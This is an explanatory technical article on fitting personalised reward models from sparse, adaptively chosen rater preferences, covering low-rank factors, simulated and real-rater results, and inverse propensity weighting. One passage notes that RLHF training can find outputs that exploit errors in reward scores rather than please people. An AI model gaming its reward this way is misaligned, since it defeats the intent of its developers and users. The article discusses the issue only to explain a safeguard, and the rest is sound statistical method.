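# Estimating reward models from sparse, adaptively chosen human preferences with low-rank factors and inverse propensity weighting

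## Reward models and the table of rater preferences

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and an AI system's output and returns a numerical score for how much people would like that output. Developers fit the function to people's judgements of earlier outputs, then use it to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers. The technique became widely known through ChatGPT, as one stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each person judges only a few outputs, and the system that collects the judgements often uses earlier answers to choose what to ask next. Both facts can distort the fitted scores. A score averaged over everybody may also fail to match any one person's preferences.

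In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a reward that a designer has written as a formula. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe failures that occur when the formula doesn't match the designer's intention, such as programs quitting a game early because staying in it lost them points. Nobody has a formula for "a helpful reply", but people can recognise a better reply when they see one. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a core intuition for why preference data work so well is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

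### From a judgement to a score

Collecting preferences requires a prompt, one or more candidate outputs, and a rater, meaning anyone who judges outputs, whether for pay or as an ordinary user. A query is one request to a rater for a judgement. It may ask for a rating of one output, say on a scale from 1 to 5, or for a choice between two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example in which someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred its reply. But as Lambert points out, a choice shows only that one output was better than the other, and both may be right or both wrong.

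Turning many such choices into scores takes an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives every output $i$ a score $s_i$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}},$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose two outputs have scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, and the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring output is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 0.73, so comparisons can reveal differences between scores but never their absolute level.

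Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice, and fitting minimises the total. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the higher-scoring output and 1.31 if the rater picked the other one. A reward model also has to score outputs that nobody has judged, so developers use a model that computes scores from the text instead of storing a separate number for each output. In the standard construction that Lambert describes, they take a language model, add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the prompt and the output into one number, and train the network on the comparisons.

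The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. In RLHF, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model because, as Liu and colleagues explain, training may otherwise find outputs that exploit errors in the scores instead of outputs that people like. Errors in a reward model matter more than errors in, say, an opinion poll, because optimisation selects for them. Kaufmann and colleagues stress that keeping the reward model separate lets developers test it in isolation. Other AI systems now supply many of the judgements, though according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset.

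### A table with almost nothing in it

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the rater. If one rater prefers $i$ to $j$ and another prefers $j$ to $i$, the model treats their answers as noisy measurements of the same difference, $s_i - s_j$. This is reasonable if the raters disagree because of random mistakes, but misleading if they want different things.

A preference table represents raters separately, with a row for each rater and a column for each prompt or output. Each entry is the rating that the rater would give on average, or the corresponding score. Using a standard reward model amounts to assuming that all the rows are identical. Learning what each rater prefers requires estimating the rows separately, including entries for which no rating was collected.

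Nearly all of the cells are empty, even in the PRISM dataset, which is among the richest public collections. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries filled in a survey, and 1,396 of them went on to converse with language models. Participants wrote their own prompts. At the start of each conversation, they rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The study produced 8,011 conversations, 27,172 prompts with their replies, and 68,371 rated replies. Each rater contributed about 19 prompts and 49 ratings on average, in a paid task that took an average of 70 minutes. But the models wrote each reply live for one person, and only that person rated it. A table with a row for each of the 1,396 raters and a column for each of the 68,371 rated replies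 has about 95 million cells, and the data fill one in 1,396 of them, or 0.07 per cent. Recruiting more raters on the same plan would make the fraction smaller, since each new rater adds a row and new columns.

How full the table is depends on what its columns represent. PRISM used 21 language models, and the average participant rated 14 of them, so a table of raters by models is about two-thirds full. But each entry then averages over whatever that rater happened to ask. Kirk and colleagues found that the subject of conversation changes the ranking of models. The open model zephyr-7b did well on controversial topics and poorly when participants could ask about anything, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. Coarse columns make the table fuller partly by discarding the information a reward model needs, namely how a rater would judge a particular reply to a particular prompt.

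Between those extremes, one can group prompts that mean the same thing. One such group in PRISM, around the question "Does God exist?", included seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People's preferences still differed within these groups, so the disagreement in the data doesn't come only from people asking about different things.

Public voting sites collect far more judgements, but fewer from each rater. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) counted 243,329 conversations with votes from 90,051 users by January 2024, fewer than three per user. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers in the site's log up to August 2024, or 3.7 each. The identifiers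 come from network addresses, so they only approximate people. The log covers 129 models, which makes 8,256 possible pairs, though the site never offered all of them at once. The number of votes has since grown mostly because more people vote, so the votes remain thinly spread. At the end of June 2026, Arena (2026) reported more than 82 million votes in total and more than 10 million monthly users.

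Recovering a row from three votes requires information from other rows. A common approach is to assume latent factors, a few hidden traits that raters share to different degrees.

### Why the next query depends on earlier answers

If a platform chose raters, prompts and outputs at random, the few filled cells would at least be representative of the empty ones. Platforms seldom choose at random, and they have good reasons not to.

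Collecting comparisons costs money. Lambert describes a contract of about half a million dollars, small for the industry, under which a supplier delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. Comparisons help training most when the outputs come from a recent version of the model being trained, so a team may retrain on one batch and use the updated model to generate outputs for the next. Earlier answers then shape later queries, even if nobody planned an adaptive procedure.

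A second reason is that some queries are more informative than others. When a strong model meets a weak one, the outcome is nearly certain, so the vote adds little information. Chiang and colleagues therefore concentrated votes on closely matched pairs. They also developed a rule that picks each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval. In a simulation based on real votes, they needed 4,400 samples to estimate the win rates between pairs of models to a set precision, compared with 6,800 under random choice. The saving was much smaller for the models' overall scores, which took 16,400 samples instead of 17,200.

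Platforms also have to introduce new models and keep visitors satisfied. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's policy as of April, states that models typically have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments that include extra sampling for new and leading models. Arena has explained elsewhere that it shows the best models more often to improve the user experience. Earlier votes determine which models count as best. To compensate for the uneven sampling, Arena reweights the votes when it computes scores. This correction requires knowing each query's propensity, the probability that the platform asked it.

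In PRISM, the software kept only the model that the participant rated highest in the opening turn. That model generated both replies in every later turn, so the other models received no further ratings in that conversation.

Such situations are usually described as bandit problems, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". In a bandit problem, a decision maker repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the chosen arm. Duan, Li and Xia (2024), in *Online Policy Learning and Inference by Matrix Completion*, describe the resulting dilemma between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means choosing the arm that looks best on present evidence. Exploration means trying other arms to learn about them, at the risk of a worse reward now. In human feedback, an arm is a response to show or a pair of responses to compare, and the reward may be the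 rater's rating. A platform that only exploited could drop a good response after two unusually low ratings and never discover the mistake. Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods already treat the prompt as the situation and the response as the action in a bandit problem.

### Three kinds of rater

A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong when a single score is used to represent everyone's preferences. Three equally common kinds of rater judge three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C. The first kind ranks them A-B-C from best to worst, the second B-C-A, and the third C-A-B. Each rater gives three points to their favourite, two to the middle response and one to the last. The preference table below has one row for each kind of rater.

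| Kind of rater | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B-C-A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C-A-B | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each rater here is consistent, but pooling their comparisons without regard to who made them produces a cycle of majority preferences, known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox. A beats B with probability 2/3 because the A-B-C and C-A-B raters prefer A. B beats C with probability 2/3 because the A-B-C and B-C-A raters prefer B, and C beats A with probability 2/3 because the B-C-A and C-A-B raters prefer C.

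No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this cycle of preferences. A probability of 2/3 corresponds to a score difference of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so $s_A - s_B$, $s_B - s_C$ and $s_C - s_A$ would all have to equal 0.69. Their sum would then be 2.08, but these three differences add up to zero for any scores. Collecting more votes would not help, because the model ignores which rater cast each vote. Averaging the ratings does no better, since each column has a mean of 2 and the responses therefore look equally good, even though every rater has a clear favourite.

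Real preferences are hardly this symmetrical, and PRISM offers no evidence of an exact cycle, but its participants did differ in which models they preferred. In the representative US sample of Kirk and colleagues, even the most popular model had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's top choice when it appeared with three others drawn at random.

### A method from another field

The proposal is to estimate each row of the preference table separately, using a method that Duan and colleagues devised for the matrix completion bandit. Raters would correspond to the rows in that method, prompts to the columns, and candidate responses to the arms. The method would fill in a rater's missing entries from similarities among raters and prompts, and it would keep some random exploration, with known probabilities, while judgements came in. It would use those probabilities to correct the estimates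 for uneven sampling and to put a confidence interval around each rater's preference between two responses. Duan and colleagues applied their method to parking prices in San Francisco and to supermarket discounts, but they did not study human feedback. Their theorems assume numerical rewards, hidden tables that stay fixed, and requests that arrive uniformly at random. A choice between two responses is not a numerical reward. Extending the method to raters and comparisons therefore needs new derivations, and the extension has not yet been tested directly.

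## Low-rank structure in rater preferences

Filling in a rater's row from a few votes requires an assumption about how raters resemble one another. The usual assumption is that the preference table has low rank, meaning that a few hidden traits of raters and outputs account for all of its entries.

### Rank and the number of unknowns

Let the preference table $M$ have $d_1$ rows for raters and $d_2$ columns for outputs. Its rank is the smallest number $r$ for which one can write

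$$M = UV^\top,$$

where $U$ has $d_1$ rows and $r$ columns, and $V$ has $d_2$ rows and $r$ columns. Row $u_i$ of $U$ holds $r$ numbers for rater $i$, and row $v_j$ of $V$ holds $r$ numbers for output $j$. The entry $M_{ij}$ is their inner product, $u_{i1}v_{j1} + \dots + u_{ir}v_{jr}$. These numbers are the latent factors. One factor might turn out to track length, with $v_j$ recording how long output $j$ is and $u_i$ how much rater $i$ likes long outputs, but nothing in the fitting guarantees factors that have names.

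A table without structure has $d_1d_2$ unknowns, while the factorised one has about $r(d_1+d_2)$. With 1,000 raters, 1,000 outputs and rank 5, that is 10,000 unknowns instead of a million. (The exact count is $r(d_1+d_2-r)$, because different pairs of $U$ and $V$ can produce the same table.)

The example with responses A, B and C shows the arithmetic. Subtracting 2 from every score leaves each comparison unchanged and gives

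$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The third row is minus the sum of the first two, and neither of those is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. It would still be 2 with a thousand raters of these three kinds. Suppose a new rater scores A at 1 and B at 0 but never sees C. The vector for A is $(1,-1)$ and the vector for B is $(0,1)$, so the rater's vector must satisfy $u_1-u_2=1$ and $u_2=0$, which gives $(1,0)$. The vector for C is $(-1,0)$, so the predicted score for C is $-1$. A table of rank 1 could not represent these raters, because its rows are all multiples of a single row, so raters can only share one ranking, reverse it or be indifferent.

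Some sparse tables can't be recovered even if they have low rank. If the columns are PRISM's replies, even a rank-1 table has 69,766 unknowns, more than the number of ratings. Worse, because only one person rated each reply, no ratings connect it to the replies that other people saw. The coarser table of raters by language models has 4,242 unknowns at rank 3 and roughly 19,500 filled entries.

### Eccentric raters and outputs

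If 1,000 raters each score the same 1,000 outputs, and every score is 0 except for a single 10, the table of scores has rank 1. A platform that collects a random 1% of the scores misses the 10 with probability 0.99. No algorithm can then distinguish this table from one containing only zeros, because every collected score is 0 in both cases.

Guarantees for matrix completion exclude such cases by requiring incoherence, which means that every factor is spread over many rows and many columns. To measure this for raters, take the $r$-dimensional space that the columns of $U$ span. Let $p_i$ be the squared length of the projection onto that space of the vector with a 1 for rater $i$ and a 0 for everyone else. The $p_i$ always add up to $r$, so their average is $r/d_1$. The coherence compares the largest with the average:

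$$\mu = \frac{d_1}{r}\max_i p_i.$$

Coherence equals 1 when all raters have equal weight in the factors, as in the A, B, C table, and reaches $d_1/r$ when a factor has weight on only one rater. The table with a single 10 has a coherence of 1,000. The same formula applies to outputs, and recovery requires more random entries as coherence increases.

A more realistic eccentric rater might share five factors with everyone else but also judge replies by a sixth trait that matters to no other rater, so the other 999 rows hold no information about how this rater uses it. A five-factor fit can only approximate the rater's preferences with the shared factors, and a six-factor fit would need the rater to judge nearly every output. Unusual outputs cause the same problem. If only one reply is in Welsh, ratings of the English replies don't show which raters can read it.

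### Models with and without features

The simplest version treats the factors as free parameters and uses no description of the rater or the text. The matrix completion bandit of Duan and colleagues does this, which suits a shop with a fixed list of products. Language models have no fixed list of outputs. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) note in *LoRe* that the number of possible items is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length, with vocabularies of 32,000 tokens or more and texts of thousands of tokens. This kind of model can fill in missing judgements of outputs that some raters have judged, but it has no factors for a new reply.

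A second version starts from known facts about the rater. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, propose a method called LoCo-RLHF with the reward

$$x^\top \Theta\, \phi,$$

where $x$ lists rater features such as age and education, $\phi$ is a vector that a pretrained language model computes from the prompt and the answer, and $\Theta$ is an unknown matrix of low rank. For the question "What is a star?", a suitable $\Theta$ could give a five-year-old's features a high reward for a simple answer and a scientist's features a high reward for a technical one. If $x$ has $d_x$ entries and $\phi$ has $d_\phi$, the model has about $r(d_x+d_\phi)$ unknowns instead of $d_xd_\phi$. In one of their simulations, with 20 rater features, 29 output features and rank 3, this is 147 instead of 580. The model can score outputs for a rater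 who has answered no queries at all. But it gives identical scores to two raters with the same recorded features, however much they disagree.

The third version learns the output features and gives each rater a set of weights on them:

$$r_i(x,y) = w_i^\top \phi_\theta(x,y).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output, $\phi_\theta$ is a neural network that returns a few numbers for each prompt and output, and $w_i$ holds the weights of rater $i$. The probability that the rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is the logistic function of $w_i^\top(\phi_\theta(x,y)-\phi_\theta(x,y'))$. Three groups arrived at this design at about the same time. Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe, for low-rank reward modelling. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) call theirs PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) call theirs reward-feature models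 in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. Developers first fit the network and all the raters' weights together. For a new rater, they freeze the network and estimate only the weights, using ordinary logistic regression with a handful of unknowns.

Fitting the weights and features jointly is harder because they are multiplied together, so many combinations fit equally well. Shenfeld and colleagues found that results varied widely with the random starting values. They therefore start from a singular value decomposition, which finds the best low-rank approximation to the table of observed choices, and then penalise large weights. PReF also chooses each new rater's queries adaptively.

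Only the versions with output features produce a reward model, because only they can score a new reply from its text. A free table can estimate how a rater would judge existing replies, but training on those estimates would require another model that reads text.

The number of factors is not directly comparable across methods, because they constrain raters' weights differently. LoRe requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1, so each row is a mixture of basis rows. Mixtures of two rows lie on a line segment, but the three rows of the A, B, C table form a triangle, so LoRe would need three basis functions where signed weights need two. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in simulated raters with opposed tastes. LoRe was right 50.9 per cent of the time with one basis function,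 no better than chance, and 88.8 per cent with two. The paper's own method, which uses signed weights, reached 89.0 per cent with one.

*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) imposes low rank on the reward models instead of the table of scores, which need not be low-rank. Each rater gets a separately adjusted reward model, but all the adjustments are built from one shared matrix. On choices between summaries of Reddit posts, the method was right 74.65 per cent of the time, compared with 73.25 per cent for the best earlier algorithm.

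### Clusters and graphs as alternatives

Sorting raters into groups is an older way of sharing information between them. If everybody in a group has the same row, a table with $k$ groups has at most $k$ different rows, so its rank is at most $k$. Clustering is therefore a special case of low rank, and LoCo-RLHF reduces to it when $x$ records only which of several known groups a rater belongs to. A rater's group is easier to learn from a few answers than a list of weights, but the number of groups needed grows quickly when tastes combine. Shenfeld and colleagues gave each simulated rater two traits from seven pairs of opposites, such as verbose and concise. This produces 84 kinds of rater, which would need 84 clusters but only about seven signed factors if the effects of the two traits add up.

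*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) represents raters and responses as points in a graph, with links recording which responses each rater preferred or rejected. A neural network repeatedly updates each point's vector from those of its neighbours, so two raters can influence each other's vectors through a third even if they have no response in common. The score is again the inner product of a rater's vector and a response's vector, so this stage is still a low-rank model, but it computes the factors differently. A second stage passes the rater's vector to a reward model that takes text as input and can therefore score new responses. For a new rater, the method averages the vectors of existing raters who liked the same responses, giving more weight to those whose predicted choices agree with the new rater's answers.

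The chains need overlap. Since no two PRISM participants rated the same reply, a graph of that dataset would fall into 1,396 separate pieces.

### Results with simulated raters

Personalising scores with a low-rank model helps only to the extent that disagreement between raters is stable and follows a pattern. Barreto and colleagues give the example of two answers that 51 and 49 per cent of people prefer. A system that doesn't know who is asking can satisfy at most 51 per cent of people, while one that knows each person's preference can satisfy everybody. But the same split would occur if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose the first answer with probability 0.51, and knowing the rater would then not help.

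The following table gives the percentage of new raters' choices that models predicted correctly, with and without terms for the individual.

| Study and data | Raters | New raters | Comparisons from each | Shared model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, PersonalLLM | simulated | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| Choi and colleagues, four groups | simulated | 100 | 16 | 55.7 | 61.6 |
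| Bose and colleagues, Reddit summaries | people | 20 | 50 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | people | 643 | about 4 | 61.0 | 71.0 |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | people | 60 | 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 |

The simulated gains are large, but the simulated preferences were built to have low-rank structure, so these experiments show only that a method can find a few factors when they exist. In PersonalLLM, a dataset of prompts with answers from eight language models, ten existing reward models score every answer. Bose and colleagues created each rater as a random mixture of those ten, so the true table of raters' scores has rank 10 at most. The figures above are for raters who each follow one of the ten closely. When Bose and colleagues made the raters more alike, the advantage over a shared model shrank from 6.9 points to 3. Choi and colleagues simulated 10,000 raters who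 belonged to groups with different priorities, such as helpfulness or honesty.

Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments with PReF give some idea of how many base functions to fit. They needed several judgements of each reply, which PRISM lacks, so they used language models to simulate its participants. With 40 comparisons per rater, accuracy improved little beyond six base functions, and the singular values of the training table levelled off at about the same point. After fewer than ten answers, PReF beat a shared model by 10 to 15 per cent on AUC-ROC, a measure of how well scores separate preferred from rejected responses. However, the simulated participants may vary in fewer ways than real people do.

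Barreto and colleagues defined raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Their model had to learn its own features. With 32 or more of them, its accuracy hardly depended on how much the raters disagreed, so the useful number of learned features was well above the 13 that generated the choices. With ten comparisons from a new rater, it predicted about 70 per cent of choices correctly. They also refitted the last layer of a reward model trained without rater identities, separately for each rater. This worked no better than the shared model, apparently because features learned from pooled data had lost what distinguished the raters.

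The same work includes a theorem about how to spend a budget of comparisons. Suppose that $m$ randomly drawn raters give $n$ comparisons each. For a given model and a large $m$, the gap between its average error on these data and its error over the whole population is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n}+B\right)},$$

where $W$ is the average variance of the error within a rater and $B$ is the variance between raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only $W/n$, so with a fixed group of raters part of the gap never goes away. For a fixed total $mn$, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a new draw of a rater. That is good advice for learning shared features, but one comparison can't determine a rater's own weights. A platform that wants personal estimates needs many raters for the features and several answers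 from each person whose row it wants to fill in.

### Results with real raters

The Reddit data come from 40 paid workers who chose between two summaries of a post. Bose and colleagues learned the basis from 20 of them and tested it on the other 20. With 100 training comparisons per worker, LoRe scored 6.2 points higher than the shared model on the new workers. With 150, the gap shrank to the 2.4 points in the table, mostly because the shared model improved. Part of the shared model's deficit therefore came from too little data rather than an inability to represent disagreement.

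The ten-point gain on PRISM is less trustworthy. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with *LoRe* stored each chosen reply as plain text and each rejected reply as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the winner from the punctuation. When they formatted both replies alike, LoRe's accuracy on held-out data fell from about 98 per cent to about 59, no better than the reward model it had started from. Private correspondence with the LoRe team indicated that the bug had affected the published accuracies. The published figure for PRISM was 71 per cent, not 98, so we can't infer from this correction what it would be without the bug.

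Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons, which the method used to learn their weights, and then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalised version of it. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57.4 to 76.6). This is encouraging, given that the base functions were learned entirely from simulated raters. But the experiment compared personalised answers with default ones, not with answers optimised for a shared reward model, so volunteers may have preferred some of the changes because they appeal to everyone. Also showing volunteers answers tailored to somebody else would have separated the effect of personalisation from that of general improvement.

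Eldagla and colleagues made that kind of comparison for predicted choices. Their Reward Basis Decomposition splits each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, $w_i = \bar{w} + \delta_i$. Setting every $\delta_i$ to zero makes the fitted model the same for all raters, so the difference in accuracy measures what the personal terms contribute. They applied the method to 1,029 PRISM participants and to 200 participants in Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries. The median participant in the Community Alignment sample supplied 225 comparisons.

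The personal terms did not measurably improve accuracy. On Community Alignment, the full model beat the original reward model by 3 percentage points, but removing the personal terms changed its accuracy by only 0.07 points, with a spread of 0.19 across ranks and repeated fits. Restricting the test to people with at least 200 comparisons made no difference. For new raters, accuracy was 66.6 per cent with the shared weights alone and 65.4 per cent after adapting to five comparisons. In both datasets, the weights fitted to one person predicted that person's choices about as well as the weights fitted to another person chosen at random. LoRe, refitted on the corrected data, scored 99.5 per cent on its training comparisons and 61 per cent on new ones, and performed worse with more basis functions.

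A null result like this could mean that the method is too weak to find personal preferences. To check, Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in PRISM's data, giving two groups of raters opposite tastes. With 15 comparisons per rater, the personal model reached 88 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for a shared model. PRISM therefore has enough data per person for the method to detect a strong, simple difference in taste. The method could still have missed weaker differences or differences of another form.

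If raters differ in ways these models miss, the text representation is one likely reason. Eldagla and colleagues used fixed features from a reward model that does not distinguish between raters, and the refitting experiment of Barreto and colleagues suggests that such features may omit what people disagree about. Training the features on identified raters might do better, but Barreto and colleagues have shown this only for simulated raters. Among real raters, the clearest advantage over a shared model is still a few points on Reddit summaries, from 20 workers. For PRISM and Community Alignment, current methods may be unable to find a better description than a rank of 1 with nearly equal weights for all raters.

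### Views that few raters hold

A low-rank fit keeps the factors that explain most of the data, so it can discard the preferences of a small group, which contributes little data. Suppose 950 raters score four responses $(1,-1,0,0)$ and another 50 score them $(0,0,1,-1)$. The table of scores has rank 2. The best rank-1 approximation in squared error reproduces the majority's scores exactly and accounts for 95 per cent of the sum of squared scores, but it gives each of the other 50 raters a row of zeros, as if they had no preferences.

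A minority's views are at risk only if they depend on traits the majority ignores. If the 50 had scored the responses $(-1,1,0,0)$, the exact opposite of the majority, one factor with a negative weight would have described their scores perfectly.

Average accuracy can hide such a failure. In Choi and colleagues' simulation of two equally large groups, a shared model was right 61.8 per cent of the time overall. Its accuracy was 74.5 per cent on pairs where the groups agreed, but 49.9 per cent, about chance, where they disagreed. If one group were a small minority, overall accuracy would be higher while accuracy for that group would be lower.

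The same arithmetic limits the negative findings on real raters. If 2 per cent of people gained ten points of accuracy from personal terms, the average would rise by 0.2 points, about as much as it varied between fits in the Community Alignment experiment. LoRe's training objective averages the errors within each rater first, so everyone counts equally, whereas Reward Basis Decomposition pools all comparisons and gives more weight to people who answered more queries. Neither objective protects a small group. A developer who selects the rank by average accuracy should therefore also check accuracy on contested pairs and within separate groups of raters, and add factors if a group's predictions are no better than chance.

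## How adaptive query selection biases an estimate

If a platform uses earlier answers to choose its next query, the filled cells of the preference table are a selected sample, and estimates can be biased even when every rater answers honestly. Small-sample bias distorts averages of a few answers. Misspecification bias arises when a platform samples unevenly and fits a model that cannot match the raters' preferences, and collecting more answers does not remove it. Shrinkage bias comes from the fitting procedure and would occur even in a full table. Dividing each answer by its propensity, the probability that its cell was queried, addresses the effects of selection but does not reduce shrinkage bias.

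### Propensity

Let $H_{t-1}$ be the record of all queries and answers before step $t$, and let $X_t$ be what the platform knows about the current situation, such as who the rater is and what prompt they typed. The propensity of a query $q$ is the probability of asking it, given that information:

$$\pi_t(q) = P(Q_t = q \mid H_{t-1}, X_t).$$

Suppose a platform can compare three pairs of responses. With probability 0.8 it picks the pair whose result is most uncertain, and otherwise it draws one of the three at random. The probability of choosing a pair is called its propensity, which is $0.8 + 0.2/3$, or about 0.87, for the most uncertain pair and about 0.07 for each of the others. If the next answer makes another pair the most uncertain, the propensities change. Inverse propensity weighting must use the propensity at the time of each query rather than the pair's final share of queries, which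 might be a third for every pair.

### Asking again after a favourable answer

Suppose that raters approve of a response half the time. A platform shows it to one rater, shows it to a second only if the first approves, and averages the answers. The average is 0 with probability 1/2, because the first rater disapproves and the platform stops. It is 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. The expected average is therefore

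$$\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \cdot 1 = 0.375,$$

although the true rate is 0.5.

Each individual answer is as likely to be favourable as unfavourable, so over 1,000 such responses the platform would collect about 1,500 answers, about 750 of them favourable. The error appears when each response gets its own average, because a favourable first answer is averaged with a second one and an unfavourable first answer is not. A preference table is vulnerable to this error because it needs a separate estimate for each cell. The direction of the error depends on the rule for seeking a second answer. If the platform sought one only after a disapproval, the expected average would be 0.625.

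To correct the estimate, the platform has to sometimes ask a second rater even after a disapproval, say with probability 0.1. It then applies inverse propensity weighting (IPW), which divides each answer by its propensity, the probability that the platform asked for it. The second answer's propensity is 1 after an approval and 0.1 after a disapproval. The platform counts the second answer as zero if it didn't ask for one, adds the first answer, and divides the total by two.

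| First answer | Second answer | Probability | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | approve | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| approve | disapprove | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| disapprove | not asked | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| disapprove | approve | 0.025 | 0.5 | 5 |
| disapprove | disapprove | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted estimate has an expected value of exactly 0.5. The extra queries alone raise the expected unweighted average only from 0.375 to 0.3875.

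Weighting corrects the bias but makes individual estimates noisier, and it can produce an estimate of 5 for a rate that cannot exceed 1. For a single response, the root-mean-square error is 0.83 with weights and 0.43 without, so the biased average is usually the better guess. Weighting helps when many estimates are combined, as they are in a low-rank fit. Over 1,000 such responses, the mean of the weighted estimates is typically within 0.03 of the truth, while the mean of the unweighted averages is near 0.39.

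The general argument takes one line. Let $Y_t(q)$ be the answer that the rater would give to query $q$, and let $\mathbf 1\{Q_t=q\}$ equal 1 if the platform asks $q$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$E\!\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{Q_t=q\}}{\pi_t(q)}\,Y_t(q)\,\Big|\,H_{t-1},X_t\right] = \frac{\pi_t(q)}{\pi_t(q)}\,E[Y_t(q)\mid H_{t-1},X_t].$$

Weighting each response by the inverse of its query's selection probability makes a rarely asked query contribute as much on average as a common one. Chiang and colleagues use this weighting to estimate the win rate for each pair of models on Chatbot Arena. They average over all votes, entering zero for votes on other pairs.

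Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the downward bias seen in the two-question example occurs under any selection rule with two properties. First, a higher average so far never makes the rule less likely to pick an option, other things being equal. Second, if the rule passes over an option, that option's past results don't affect which of the others it picks. Every option's expected average is then at or below its true mean, with equality only if the number of times the rule picks the option doesn't depend on that option's own results. The theorem covers epsilon-greedy selection, in which the platform usually picks the option with the highest average so far and sometimes picks one at random.

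More data removes this bias only for options that keep receiving queries. In simulations with 500 rounds and three options, Nie and colleagues found that under a rule that accounted for uncertainty, the best option's bias soon vanished because that option received most of the samples, but the worse options could remain underestimated. Under a purely greedy rule, even the best option's bias stopped shrinking before it reached zero, because in some runs the rule stopped sampling that option after poor early results. A platform with a million votes can therefore still have small-sample bias in a cell that has only two votes.

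### One ranking fitted to an uneven sample

The cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, causes an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose 45 per cent of queries compare A with B, 45 per cent compare B with C, and 10 per cent compare A with C. The platform ignores who answered and fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores.

By symmetry, the fitted gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. Call it $d$, so that the gap between A and C is $2d$. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood chooses the $d$ that solves

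$$0.45\left(\tfrac23-\sigma(d)\right)+0.10\left(\tfrac13-\sigma(2d)\right)=0.$$

Each bracket is a pair's true win rate minus its fitted win rate, and is multiplied by that pair's share of the queries. The solution is $d \approx 0.37$.

| Comparison | True win rate | Unweighted fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 66.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| B over C | 66.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| A over C | 33.3% | 67.5% | 50% |

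The unweighted fit gets the direction of the A–C preference wrong because it is based mainly on the many comparisons with B, which outweigh the few direct comparisons between A and C. The top-ranked response depends on which pair the platform rarely asks about. If the platform instead asked about A and B only 10 per cent of the time, B would rank first, and if it rarely asked about B and C, C would.

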